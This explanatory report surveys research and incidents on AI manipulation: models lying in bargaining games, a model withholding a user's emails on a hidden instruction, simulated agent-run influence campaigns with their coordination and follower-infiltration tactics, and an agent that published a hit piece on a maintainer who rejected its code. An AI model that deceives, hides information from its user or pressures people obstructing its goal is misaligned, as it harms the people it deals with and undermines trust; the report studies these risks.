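These findings all concern models that were told to persuade. Akbulut and colleagues distinguished a model's ability to manipulate from its tendency to do so by counting manipulative cues, such as appeals to fear or guilt and false urgency, in the conversations about public policy. Gemini 3 Pro used such cues in 30.3% of its replies when told to, and still used them in 8.8% when it had only a hidden goal and instructions not to deceive.

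Using more manipulation did not reliably make the model more persuasive. On public policy, it was about equally effective at changing people's minds in both conditions, and appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change. A company that tests its model only for manipulative language could therefore miss the conversations that influence people most. The 8.8% also does not measure fully unprompted behaviour, because the researchers gave the model its hidden goal.

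In *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent*, a workshop paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, Zaman, Nordby and Heiding (2026) tested whether a model that manipulates in one situation also does so in others. They ran six models through 13,590 scenarios in six settings: bargaining, debating, sharing a common fund, selling a product, rating candidates on a committee and sorting someone's email. They varied the rewards, how much manipulation would help, and the instructions, which ranged from a ban on manipulation to explicit permission.

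In the bargaining game, two agents divide 100 tokens in proportion to how much each claims to value them. If their true values are 20 and 80, the first agent gets 20 tokens by reporting honestly and 50 by claiming 80. The table shows how often each model overstated its value by more than 10%.

| Model | No guidance on honesty | Permission to mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1% | 39% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 6% | 30% |
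| Grok 4 | 28% | 53% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 38% | 47% |
| GPT-5.5 | 41% | 59% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47% | 53% |

The column without guidance comes closest to showing how the models behave unprompted, and several of them lied in a large share of those games. Explicitly banning lying reduced the rate to zero for all six models. A heavy enough penalty also nearly stopped the lying, except in Llama, which hardly responded to penalties.

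The main influences on manipulation differed by setting. The instructions and real penalties mattered most in bargaining, sharing and email, where an agent could misrepresent what it wanted or would do. In selling, debating and rating candidates, where it could distort facts, manipulation depended most on how badly the truth would hurt the agent's case, since a seller with a good product, for example, has little reason to lie about it. The first five settings fitted this pattern, and Zaman and colleagues correctly predicted that email would too. With only six settings, however, the difference between the two groups could still be due to chance.

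A model's rank in one setting barely predicted its rank in another. The average correlation between rankings was 0.055, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The model that manipulated most in debates did so least in sales. But a ranking of only six models is imprecise, and Zaman and colleagues based these rankings on scenarios in which the models had permission to manipulate. The low correlation is therefore better evidence about how models use that permission than about how they behave unprompted.

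The targets were also other models or scripts, so the lie rates don't show how many people would have been fooled. The practical lesson for someone choosing an agent is to test it on the job it will do. In the email setting, the researchers gave each model a hidden instruction to keep messages on a certain topic from its user. Claude refused in nearly every case. Llama had been the most honest bargainer when nobody mentioned honesty, but it held back about a fifth of those messages even when the researchers also told it never to let the topic affect how it handled them.

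## Can groups of AI agents run an influence campaign by themselves?

In simulations, groups of AI agents have run influence campaigns after a person gave them a goal. Without further orders, they wrote posts, promoted each other's posts and adjusted their tactics. Nobody has shown that such a group can change many real people's minds. Persuasion experiments have mostly tested one model talking to one person, but a group can also make an opinion look popular, which may sway people who never read an argument for it.

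### Why it pays to look popular

Feeds tend to promote posts that people have already reacted to. Truong, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying the vulnerabilities of the online public square to adversarial manipulation tactics*, model this with a simple formula. The chance that a user picks a post from their feed to reshare is proportional to:

appeal × engagement × recency

Engagement here is the number of times that accounts the user follows have shared the post. If a feed holds two equally appealing and equally recent posts, one shared by one of these accounts and the other by four, a user who reshares one of the posts will choose the second 80% of the time. An operator who controls those four accounts gets this advantage without improving the post, and each reshare by a real user raises the count for that user's followers.

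Popularity also affects people directly. *Peer-Voted LLM-Agent Stress Tests Find Feed-Induced Lexical Convergence* (Usman and Williamson, 2026) cites experiments from 2006 and 2013 in which visible signs of popularity changed what people chose and how they rated it. Following a majority is often sensible. Suppose a claim is as likely to be true as false, and nine strangers, each right 60% of the time, independently say it is true. Each one multiplies the odds by 0.6 / 0.4 = 1.5, so together they raise the odds to about 38 to 1. If one operator runs all nine accounts, the reader sees the same nine posts, but they contain at most one person's worth of evidence, so the odds are at most 1.5 to 1.

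Accounts are cheap, but until recently somebody had to write the posts for each one or have them all repeat a script. Language models remove most of that work. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025) points out that private sellers also offer fake likes and followers at very low prices.

### Ten operators and forty readers

The best-known test of whether agents can organise a campaign comes mainly from the University of Southern California. *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents* (Orlando, Saeedi and colleagues, 2025), a paper at The Web Conference 2026, describes a small imitation of X with 50 agents, all running on Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. Ten were operators, prompted to promote a political candidate and spread a hashtag that only they knew at the start. The other 40 played ordinary users, with profiles drawn from real Twitter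 accounts. Half of these users agreed with the campaign's politics and half did not.

The operators worked under three conditions. In the first, they knew only the goal. In the second, they also knew who their teammates were. In the third, they received performance figures every five steps and proposed tactics, which a separate program combined into a joint plan. Each condition ran three times, for 50 steps each time.

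| Measure | Goal only | Teammates known | Joint planning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operators' reshares that went to other operators | 82% | 96% | 94% |
| Operators' comments that went to other operators | 48% | 63% | 65% |
| Overlap in what operators reshared (0 to 1) | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.35 |
| Original posts containing the hashtag | 42% | 47% | 54% |
| Reshares by ordinary users per operator post | 0.75 | 1.02 | 1.19 |
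| Average number of posts in the chain an operator's post set off | 3.84 | 4.26 | 4.56 |

The operators coordinated about as closely when they knew who their teammates were as when they planned together, a result Orlando and colleagues consider one of their most interesting. One agent wrote that it was resharing a post because several teammates had already engaged with it. In the planning sessions, the operators came up with tactics that human campaigns also use, such as boosting posts that were already doing well and agreeing on key phrases.

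But the operators mostly reshared each other's posts even when they knew only the campaign's goal. They chose a fellow operator 82% of the time, compared with about 18% for an agent that reshared evenly from the other 49 accounts. Presumably they looked for posts that served the campaign, and most of those came from other operators. The effect of naming the teammates is also uncertain, because the prompt that named them may have included other help. According to the paper, no condition gave the agents explicit guidelines for coordinating, but its appendix describes that prompt as adding "explicit instructions for coordination", which may explain part of the effect.

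The evidence that coordination helped the campaign spread is weaker. With the goal alone, the hashtag's share of original posts varied so much between the three runs (a standard deviation of 19 percentage points) that the 12-point rise could easily be chance. The chains of reshares and replies grew by a statistically significant 19%, but the audience did not become more diverse. Users who already agreed with the campaign picked up the hashtag quickly, over 80% of them after seeing ten or fewer operator posts containing it, while those who disagreed took longer. Using a hashtag doesn't mean supporting the candidate, and the study did not measure whether anyone's opinion changed.

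People chose the goal and the team in the study, but not the individual posts, although the university announced it under a headline about campaigns "without human direction". The announcement, *USC Study Finds AI Agents Can Autonomously Coordinate Propaganda Campaigns* (Ballon, 2026), describes a hostile government or political operative making both choices before the agents take over. It also reports that a later version with 500 agents gave consistent results. Every reader in the study was a language model, so the study shows that agents can divide up the work of a campaign, but not that the campaign would succeed.

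An operator also needs a model that will spread fabrications. If the most capable models refuse, a weaker one may still be enough to run a campaign. In *False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks* (2026), more capable models sometimes refused, but Qwen3-8B, a small open model, did not, and its posts still influenced agents running on several other models.

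### What would be new about a swarm

In a January 2026 article in *Science*, Schroeder and colleagues give the fullest account of where this could lead. They define a malicious AI swarm as a set of agents that have persistent identities and memories, pursue a shared goal in different voices, adapt to people's reactions, need little human oversight and can work across platforms.

Older botnets could post a lot, but they repeated themselves, which made them easy to spot. Human operators wrote better posts but were slow and expensive. A swarm of AI agents could post as much as a botnet while varying its posts as human operators do. It could map who follows whom, join communities that looked receptive, and try many versions of a message to find the ones that worked. Its accounts could also stay in a community for years, long enough for other members to regard them as regulars.

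A false consensus would form gradually. AI-run accounts with no visible connection would post the same view in several separate communities, matching each community's style, and like one another's posts. Members would then see people on different sides appear to agree. Schroeder and colleagues argue that people adjust their opinions more to what their peers seem to think than to evidence. Some members would start repeating the view themselves, so real people would make up part of the apparent majority.

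Evidence supports some steps in this argument. Language models can write persuasive text and have changed people's beliefs in experiments, and AI-made deepfakes appeared in several election campaigns in 2024. The USC simulation supports the claim that agents can coordinate. The harms to democracy are forecasts, which Schroeder and colleagues describe as conditional, depending partly on how platforms rank and moderate posts. UBC Science's *AI swarms could hijack democracy* (2026), an announcement from a co-author's university, says that full-scale swarms "remain theoretical". It also quotes another co-author, Jonas Kunst, as saying, "We're not predicting outcomes".

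The warning is also hard to test. According to Live Science's *Next-generation AI 'swarms' will invade social media by mimicking human behavior*, the researchers give no timeline and say that swarms would be so hard to detect that nobody knows how widely they are already used. If so, we can infer little from a lack of sightings.

Schroeder, Kunst and others have since simulated such a campaign from planning to evaluation. In *IO Factory*, Olejnik, Dong and colleagues (2026) had 1,000 operator agents try to influence 10,000 simulated civilians, while a manager program privately guided the operators. In 13 pairs of runs, one with the campaign and one without, the campaign raised both trust in Russia and support for eating insects by 0.13 points on a 10-point scale. A separate campaign lowered trust in public institutions by 0.34 points.

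These are small changes for a campaign with one operator for every ten civilians. But Olejnik and colleagues set in advance how strongly a post could move someone, using a formula that multiplies factors such as the post's persuasiveness and the reader's trust in its source. Different settings would have produced different effects, and they say their results do not estimate real-world persuasion. The results do show that the agents could keep a long campaign going.

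### Getting people to follow

Truong and colleagues, including the computer scientist Filippo Menczer, compared ways for fake accounts to spread their posts through a simulated network. The network contained 10,006 genuine accounts, with follow links taken from real Twitter data, and about 500 fake accounts that posted only worthless content. The genuine accounts shared posts according to the formula above, and none of the accounts used a language model.

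The most harmful tactic was infiltration, which means getting genuine users to follow the fake accounts. When each genuine user had a 10% chance of following each fake account, the average quality of posts in genuine users' feeds fell to less than half its level without the fake accounts. Quality fell to just under 70% of that level when fake posts got 32 times the exposure of genuine ones, and to about 70% when every fake post was irresistible.

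With 500 fake accounts, a 10% chance of following each one means that the average user follows about 50 of them, alongside about 180 genuine accounts. Truong and colleagues tested the other two tactics at a 1% chance, or about five fake accounts per user, so the comparison partly reflects how far they pushed each tactic. Even combined, though, those two tactics lowered quality only to slightly below 70% at the 1% level. Infiltration helps a fake post by putting it into a feed and by making the followed accounts' shares count as engagement.

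Seeking followers who had large audiences did less harm than gaining followers at random. The fake posts ended up in the same feeds, where they competed with one another, and most other users saw fewer of them.

The simulation assumes that people will follow the fake accounts and never unfollow or block them. Menczer argues in an article republished by Stuff that AI makes it easier to gain followers, because an agent can chat with a sports fan about the latest game and with a news junkie about current events. He considers the threat "no longer theoretical" and cites fox8, a botnet his group found in 2023. His argument is plausible, but the simulation doesn't test it. The simulation also measures the quality of what people saw, not what they believed.

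### Do people believe a false majority?

*Multi-Agent Consensus as a Cognitive Bias Trigger in Human-AI Interaction* (Lee and Lee, 2026) tested how agreement among AI agents affects people. Each of the 127 participants gave an opinion and then discussed it over four rounds with three agents running on GPT-4o. In one group, all three agents disagreed with the participant throughout. In another, two agents agreed with the participant and one disagreed. In a third, two agents agreed at first, then switched sides one after the other.

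On factual questions, opinions changed fastest and furthest when all three agents disagreed with the participant from the start. On questions of value, the differences were smaller and less consistent. But the clearest result counts any change of opinion, including moves away from the agents' view. Some participants hardened their position because the agents sounded repetitive or scripted, which they took as a sign of coordinated pressure. A swarm whose agents sounded more varied might avoid that reaction.

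Agents can also influence a group without running a campaign. In *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026), people and agents described the same abstract shape to random partners for 40 rounds. When agents made up an eighth of the group, they mostly adopted the people's descriptions. When they made up a third, they supplied 61% of the words in the final shared vocabulary, though the group agreed less than a group made up only of people. When they made up three quarters, the group agreed strongly, but on the agents' way of describing the shape.

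The agents had this influence because they ran on the same model, so they started with similar descriptions, and because they changed their descriptions less than people did. People at first resisted copying partners they took to be AI, but gradually adopted the agents' wording as it became the norm. However, they had little reason to care how anyone described a shape, and would probably defend a political view for longer.

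Having more accounts may not help if they don't reach more people. Usman and Williamson exposed groups of 12 simulated users to posts arguing for one side of an issue, either from one account or from four. Each user saw the same number of posts either way, and four accounts did not reliably change opinions more than one did. The experiment hardly tests false consensus, though, because users saw only one of the campaign's posts per round and never saw several accounts agree at the same time.

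### Why such a campaign might fail

Fake accounts can easily like each other's posts, but getting real people to read them is much harder. Schroeder and colleagues give the example of Russia's 2016 operation on Twitter, where 1% of users saw 70% of the content, with no detectable effect on opinions or turnout. They attribute this partly to the limits of human labour, which AI could ease. But Graphika's *Cheap Tricks* finds that documented campaigns using AI still reach few real people, judging by engagement. At the ratio in Olejnik and colleagues' simulation, one operator for every ten users, a campaign on a platform with 20 million users would involve two million accounts.

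Platforms would remove many of those accounts. Agents can reword their posts with almost no effort, but they cannot boost each other without leaving a record of who boosted whom. In the USC simulation, operators' reshares overlapped about three times as much as those of ordinary users, and their posts were also far more alike. *How does Twitter account moderation work?* points out that platforms do not openly disclose how they find and remove harmful accounts, so outsiders can't easily judge how well platforms use such clues. Luca Luceri, one of the USC researchers, told Ballon that platforms may also hesitate to remove bots because doing so reduces their number of active users.

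Kevin Leyton-Brown, a co-author of the *Science* article, expects people to stop trusting strangers online, but warns in UBC Science's announcement that this could give celebrities more influence and make it harder for genuine grassroots messages to spread. In small communities, a sudden influx of newcomers would look suspicious. Schroeder told Live Science that more sophisticated agents could manage with fewer accounts, which would make them less conspicuous there but would also make it harder to fake a majority.

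The simulations may exaggerate the danger because their simulated users follow the crowd too readily. *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?* (2025) describes a replication of the herd effect on Reddit, where an early like or dislike leads others to react the same way. The effect was stronger among language-model agents than among people. In Hansen and Lee's financial experiments, however, language models followed the crowd less than people did, so the simulations could also understate the danger. Another problem with the USC study is that the same model wrote the propaganda and simulated the public. A model may be unusually susceptible to arguments in its own style, or at least unusually likely to repeat them.

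## What has been seen on real markets and platforms?

In the best-documented cases outside the laboratory, people decided to mislead others and used software to help. The software made far more of the decisions in some cases than in others. A futures trader switched his spoofing program on and off with a mouse, while an AI agent that attacked a volunteer programmer in February 2026 may have chosen to do so itself. Brokers have also begun to let customers' agents trade with real money. This indicates how many agents could now affect a market, but it doesn't show whether any of them has manipulated one.

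### A spoofing program built to order

Navinder Sarao, a London trader, dealt in futures on the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. From late 2008 he had programmers build software to place false orders for him. Sarao admitted the findings in the US District Court for the Northern District of Illinois' *Consent Order of Permanent Injunction, Civil Monetary Penalty, and Other Equitable Relief* (2016), which describes two programs.

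Sarao's first technique was to place four to six very large sell orders, at least three or four price steps above the best offer. Whenever the market moved, his program moved the orders within about half a second, so that other traders could see them but were unlikely to trade against them. His second technique kept an order at the back of the exchange's queue. The exchange fills orders at the same price in the sequence they arrive, and it moves an order to the back if its owner makes it larger. When other traders joined the queue behind Sarao's order, the program added one contract to it, which put those traders in front.

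Sarao activated the first program 3,653 times. Of the 19,888 orders it placed, only 90 traded even in part. In an average activation, it displayed about $129 million of sell orders for seven minutes, and the price fell by slightly more than one step. He earned at least $9.7 million this way, or about $2,600 per activation. His genuine trades were at least 1.7 times as profitable per contract while the program was running.

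Like the learning agent in Byrd's simulation, Sarao risked having his false orders accepted. In February 2009 he complained to a programmer that he was "getting hit on my spoofs all the time" and asked for changes. He also wanted to vary the size of his orders to hide the pattern. His programs were not AI agents, because Sarao chose the goal, the method and the moment, and the programs only adjusted the orders.

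But Sarao's case supports the most doubtful assumption in the simulations, that victims keep responding to false orders. Real traders did so thousands of times between 2010 and 2015, in one of the world's most heavily traded futures contracts. Many of them used automated systems that tracked order imbalances, and a learning algorithm could exploit those systems as easily as Sarao did.

Sarao's part in the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when American share prices plunged and largely recovered within minutes, is less clear. According to the CFTC's *Federal Court in Chicago Orders U.K. Resident Navinder Singh Sarao to Pay* (2016), an announcement by the American futures regulator, the first program ran for more than four hours that day, and its orders made up 20 to 29% of the sell side of the order book. The regulator says the resulting imbalance contributed to a loss of liquidity, which caused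 the crash "in conjunction with other market events". A lawyer's commentary, FindKnowDo's *CFTC Proposes Consent Order to Resolve Price Manipulation and Spoofing Case*, argues that independent analyses contradict the regulator's original claim that Sarao caused the crash. He also ran the program on many other days without a crash, which suggests it was not enough to cause one by itself. The court ordered him to pay more than $38 million, and he pleaded guilty to spoofing and wire fraud in a separate criminal case.

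### Agents with brokerage accounts

Sarao had to hire programmers, but since 2026 ordinary American investors have been able to connect a language-model agent to a brokerage account and let it trade. Finder's *Is agentic trading safe?* (2026) dates the first of these services to 31 March, when the broker Public began to introduce one. Robinhood followed on 27 May, Coinbase on 11 June and SoFi later that month. Robinhood classifies the agents as third-party tools that it does not control, supervise or audit, and lawmakers have asked the securities regulator what this means for investors.

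Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Unbounded Losses, Unchecked Inputs*, examined 26 systems that use language models to trade options, which are contracts to buy or sell an asset at a fixed price. Eight came from brokers. In 17 of the 26, an agent could trade without a mandatory human step. Some checks are weaker than they seem. At the broker tastytrade, for example, an agent must rehearse each order before placing it, but the same agent runs the rehearsal and then confirms the order.

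Much of the activity is probably experimental. Wang and Saxena found 215 public projects for building such agents, 198 of them created in 2026. Of the 215, 129 appeared in the two weeks around one programming contest, and 161 had no "stars", which users of the code-sharing site GitHub give to projects that interest them. But Robinhood has about 27 million funded customers, so there could be many agents even if only a small share of those customers used them.

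These agents may be manipulated before they manipulate others. A small account can hardly move the price of a large company's shares, but an agent can buy on a false rumour, as trading agents did in the tests of AutoRedTrader. None of the 26 systems checks whether the text it reads comes from a genuine source.

The prices of crypto tokens with few buyers are much easier to move. In October 2024 Truth Terminal, an X account whose posts came from a language model, began to promote a new token called Goatseus Maximus, or GOAT. The token's total market value passed $1 billion the following month. An anonymous person, not the model, had created the token and brought it to the account's attention. The episode shows that promotion by an AI account can attract a great deal of money, but it is poor evidence that an agent would plan a pump and dump. The account did not hide that it was an AI, and Andy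 Ayrey, the researcher who built it, has said that he screened its posts.

### Influence operations that use AI as an office assistant

AI companies' reports on the misuse of their models offer the best view of how influence operations use AI. In the cases from 2026, people ran the campaigns and used chatbots for separate tasks. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (February 2026) notes that the groups behind such campaigns typically combine AI with websites and social media accounts, and may use different companies' models for different steps.

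A Russian operation in Latin America still relied on people for work that one might expect it to give to AI. It ran a false research institute, the Social Research Center, and OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* describes the invented identities behind it. Huo (2026), in *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns*, reports that the operators used ChatGPT to write reports to their superiors. They also used it to forge leaked documents. But Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, reports that local employees produced much of the institute's published research, apparently without knowing that they were working for Russians.

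An Iranian group used ChatGPT to edit articles and pitch them to real news outlets, which published nearly 100 of them, according to CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation* (2026). The seven reporters named as authors did not exist. The main obstacle for fake accounts is finding an audience, and the group got around it by publishing through outlets that already had readers and a reputation. The number of articles doesn't show how many people read them or changed their minds.

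Other operations were less successful. Another Russian group promoted the "International Burke Institute", which claimed to be a community of experts based in Israel. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) found that the campaign reached only small audiences. The model's role was again limited. Paganini's *OpenAI banned Russian ChatGPT accounts backing covert influence operation* (2026) points out that it wrote the promotional posts but not the articles on the institute's website.

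A few groups have moved towards automation. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes accounts, probably from China, that posed as Americans and Chinese immigrants. The people behind them asked ChatGPT for code to log in to several social networks and manage their interactions there. A scam network in Cambodia went further, according to OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026). It posed as a dating agency for young men in Indonesia and used an automated chatbot alongside replies that people obtained from ChatGPT by hand. Such a chatbot at least generates its own wording in each conversation, but none of this comes close to the self-directing swarms that Schroeder and colleagues forecast.

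American officials expected foreign governments to use these methods before the midterm elections of 3 November 2026. *Russia, China and Iran Harness AI for US Midterm Disinformation* (Drozdiak, 2026) reports that in mid-October it was still unclear whether they were doing so. On 20 October, the day after early voting began in Texas, a video appeared that falsely accused James Talarico, the Democratic Senate candidate, of misconduct. It was linked to Russia and probably AI-generated. The Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility* reports that AI tools from Google and Microsoft then repeated the video's false claims to users.

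Google and Microsoft had no part in the campaign, and their tools only answered questions. But a voter who saw the video and asked a chatbot about it could have received what looked like independent confirmation. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) describes tests by the Brennan Center, an American policy institute, that suggest why this can happen. The chatbots consistently rejected familiar election conspiracy theories, but most could not recognise AI-generated images, audio or video, even those they had made themselves. A chatbot can learn in training that an old rumour is false, but a new rumour with a convincing video is harder to judge.

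### Secret accounts among real users

From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich posted AI-written comments on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people state an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Live Science's *AI researchers ran a secret experiment on Reddit users* puts the total at more than 1,700. One program searched users' profiles for personal details, and others used those details to tailor the replies. The accounts posed as, among others, a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a black man who opposed Black Lives Matter.

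The researchers chose the goal and the forum and read every comment before it was posted, while the models chose the arguments. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reports that the researchers told the moderators they had checked for harmful content. They evidently approved a comment that falsely claimed to be from a rape survivor. The experiment broke the forum's ban on AI-generated comments and, in the moderators' view, Reddit's rule against misleading impersonation.

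The team's draft reported that the AI's success rate was three to six times that of human commenters, measured by how often users publicly acknowledged a change of view. The forum was a more natural setting than a paid survey, but an unusually favourable one, because people there ask to be persuaded. The acknowledgements also don't show whether the new views lasted. Personal stories persuade partly because readers believe them.

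After the researchers disclosed the experiment, the university gave the principal investigator a formal warning but declined to block publication, arguing that the insights were important and the risks minimal. 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing Formal Legal Demands Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* reports that Reddit banned the accounts and announced formal legal demands. Moderators pointed out that OpenAI had tested its models' persuasiveness on a downloaded copy of the forum, without deceiving anyone there.

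Kai-Cheng Yang and Menczer found the fox8 botnet on Twitter. Its 1,140 accounts appeared to use ChatGPT to write posts, replied to and reshared one another, and promoted suspicious websites about cryptocurrency. The operators had automated the writing and nobody removed the model's refusals, so some accounts posted sentences that began "as an AI language model". The researchers found the network by searching for that phrase.

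### The agent that attacked a programmer

In February 2026 an AI agent called MJ Rathbun submitted a small performance improvement to matplotlib, a widely used program for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain matplotlib, rejected the change. The agent then researched him and published a post of about 1,100 words that accused him of "gatekeeping" and prejudice against AI. Shambaugh investigated the incident in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, a series of posts on The Shamblog.

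The agent ran on OpenClaw, free software that lets a language model act on a computer for long periods. Its owner came forward anonymously and said they had given it almost no supervision. When the agent reported comments from other programmers, the owner usually answered with something like "you respond, dont ask me". The owner denied having ordered or read the attack, and said they had responded to the criticism that followed only by telling the agent to be more professional.

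The agent also had a file that described it as a "scientific programming God" and included an instruction not to let people bully or intimidate it. The file had no instruction to attack anyone, and it included a rule against obnoxious behaviour, though in cruder words. If the owner's account is true, the agent was pursuing a lawful goal and put public pressure on a man who stood in its way. Under definitions that count pressure as a form of manipulation, the agent would have manipulated him without anyone asking it to.

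Shambaugh considers this the most likely explanation, at 75%. He gives a 20% chance that the owner directed or approved the attack, and 5% that a person wrote it while posing as an AI. His best evidence of autonomy is that the account was active day and night for 59 hours and published the attack eight hours in. This makes a human impostor unlikely, but it is weaker evidence against the owner's involvement, because the owner could have sent the agent an instruction at any time. The owner is also anonymous, had a reason to play down any involvement, and left the agent running for six days after the attack.

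Outsiders have been sceptical of such stories. 404 Media complained in *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* that people were overhyping and misrepresenting AI agents. Its main example was a social network that MJ Rathbun had also used.

### What Moltbook's agents decided for themselves

Moltbook opened on 28 January 2026 as a forum where only AI agents were supposed to post, but its security was so poor that people could post as any agent. About 17,000 people ran the site's claimed 1.5 million agents. Within days, the agents seemed to have founded a religion, invented a secret language and declared hostility to humanity. Commentators took this as a sign of machine consciousness, and a related crypto token rose by 1,800%.

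Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, tried to separate the agents' own activity from their owners' by its timing. OpenClaw wakes an agent at regular intervals, typically every four hours or more, to read the site and decide whether to post. A person can tell it to post at any moment. Li therefore measured how irregular each agent's posts were:

coefficient of variation = standard deviation of the gaps between posts / average gap

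Suppose the gaps between one agent's posts are 4, 4, 5 and 3 hours, and another's are half an hour, half an hour, one hour and 14 hours. Both average 4 hours, but the first agent scores about 0.2 and the second well above 1. Li classed scores below 0.5 as autonomous and scores above 1 as human-influenced. The data covered 55,932 agents over two weeks, but only 9,838 had posted at least five times, the minimum needed for a score.

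| Score | Li's classification | Agents | Share of agents with a score | Share of all agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Autonomous | 1,510 | 15.3% | 2.7% |
| 0.5 to 1 | Unclear | 2,941 | 29.9% | 5.3% |
| Above 1 | Human-influenced | 5,387 | 54.8% | 9.6% |
| None | Too few posts | 46,094 | – | 82.4% |

The 54.8% is a share of Moltbook's accounts, and an irregular account may belong to a real agent whose owner sometimes prompts it. Shambaugh instead cites the figure as the share of the site's activity that came from humans posing as bots.

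The scores can also misclassify autonomous agents as human-influenced, and the reverse. An agent that wakes every four hours and posts at random on half of its visits would score about 0.7, which counts as unclear, even though nobody interfered. The site was offline for 44 hours during the study. If the calculation includes that gap, an agent that otherwise posted exactly every four hours, 21 times in a row, would score about 1.4 and count as human-influenced. An account that posts a person's advertisement on a timer, meanwhile, could count as autonomous. The typical agent in the autonomous group posted 11.3 times a day, though a four-hour cycle allows only six visits, so some of these accounts may have been simple scripts.

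Li mainly checked the method against the shutdown, after which owners had to reconnect their agents. Accounts that people were actively running should have returned first, and Li reports that 87.7% of the accounts that posted in the first six hours had irregular timing, which fits. But Li also attributes a high share of autonomous accounts over the next three days to agents that resumed before their owners did, and says these agents needed no reconnection, which contradicts the first explanation. Timing was also unrelated to the other signs of human involvement that Li examined, such as promotional language.

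The results on individual stories are more useful. Li identified the first account to post about each of six themes that had attracted attention, and none of them was clearly autonomous. The religion and the claims of consciousness came from accounts with irregular timing. The phrase "my human", which many readers found touching or sinister, echoed wording in the instructions that Moltbook gave to every agent. The first hostile manifesto came from an account in the unclear group. Li counts it as human-made because such posts fell from 0.43% to 0.06% of all posts after the shutdown. This is weak evidence, because all six themes declined, including the one that came from the site's own instructions, and fashions on a new site fade anyway.

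Moltbook also had some ordinary manipulation. Four accounts wrote 131,399 comments, about a third of the total, nearly all on one day. They sought out new posts with few votes, where an early comment is easy to see. Their comments were more varied than those of typical accounts, so a search for repeated text would have missed them. Their timing exposed them, because when several commented on the same post, their comments were typically 12 seconds apart. Li attributes the manipulation to people using tactics from human social networks.

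A post on its own is therefore very poor evidence of what an agent intends. A threat against humanity may come from a person, from the site's instructions, or from a model playing the character its owner described. Carroll and colleagues' test of intent is to change the consequences and see whether the behaviour changes, which nobody can do with a screenshot.

### Why so few cases prove so little

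The number of enforcement cases depends heavily on what regulators can prove, so these cases don't show that agents rarely manipulate people on their own initiative. On an exchange, other traders can't see who placed an order. The order book that Sarao exploited showed only the total at each price, and the regulator did not file its complaint until five years after the flash crash. Regulators can obtain the names behind the orders, but firms keep their algorithms secret, and an order looks the same whether a person designed the strategy or a program learned it. The court's findings on Sarao's intent drew on emails in which he wrote that he wanted to "spoof" the market down. The owner of an algorithm that had learned to spoof would have no reason to write such an email. Manipulation through completed trades, like the slow buying and fast selling in Tsaknaki and colleagues' simulation, would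 not leave a trail of cancelled orders.

On social platforms, investigators mostly find careless operators. The fox8 accounts gave themselves away. Reddit's spam filters eventually hid 21 of the Zurich researchers' 34 accounts, according to Administrata's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users*, a repost on a web forum, but the moderators learned of the experiment only when the team told them. The Iranian articles seemed authentic enough for editors to publish them. *Officials see gaps in election communications as AI makes foreign influence easier* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that cooperation between the federal government, the states and technology companies weakened before the midterms. Weaker cooperation makes it harder to connect one suspicious account with another.

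AI companies see more, but each sees only what people do with its own models. MJ Rathbun's owner switched between several companies' models, so that none of them saw everything the agent did, and no company can watch a model that someone runs on their own computer. The published cases are also not a representative sample. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers December 2025 to August 2026, says that the company chose the most notable and novel cases.

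The record can also exaggerate what agents do. Stories about machines turning against people spread further than stories about people using scripts, and Moltbook showed how easily a person with a script can be mistaken for such a machine. Even in the matplotlib case, which investigators have studied unusually closely, the public record contains only what the agent did on GitHub and its blog. The agent's anonymous owner has the messages that would show whether anyone told it to attack.

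## Who is liable when an agent manipulates and nobody intended it?

If an agent learns to spoof on its own and nobody at the firm running it knows, the firm has probably not broken the American ban on spoofing. In the European Union, regulators could fine the firm for the same orders, because they don't have to prove that anyone meant to mislead. Both answers are interpretations of rules written with human traders in mind.

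### The American ban on spoofing

Traders have honest reasons to cancel orders, and market makers do it constantly as prices move. A ban on spoofing therefore needs a way to separate false orders from real ones. The Dodd-Frank Act separates them by intent, banning bids and offers on futures exchanges that a trader places "with the intent to cancel" them before execution.

The CFTC's *Antidisruptive Practices Authority* (2013) explains how the American futures regulator would apply this test. Conduct is not spoofing if it is accidental, negligent or even reckless, meaning so careless that it is hard to believe the person didn't know what they were doing. But the regulator does not have to prove that the trader wanted to mislead anyone, only that they planned to cancel the order. A single order can be enough, even if part of it traded.

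Congress set lower standards for two other offences in the same section than it did for spoofing. Disrupting trade during the closing period, when the exchange sets the settlement price, is an offence even if the trader was only reckless. The ban on "violating" bids and offers, for example by paying more than the lowest price on offer, does not mention a state of mind. So lawmakers could loosen the spoofing test without creating a new kind of offence.

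### Applying the ban to an agent that taught itself

Suppose a firm trades on an American futures exchange using an agent like the one in Byrd's simulation, and told it only to make money. The agent has learned to place large bids, sell what it holds once the price rises, and cancel the bids.

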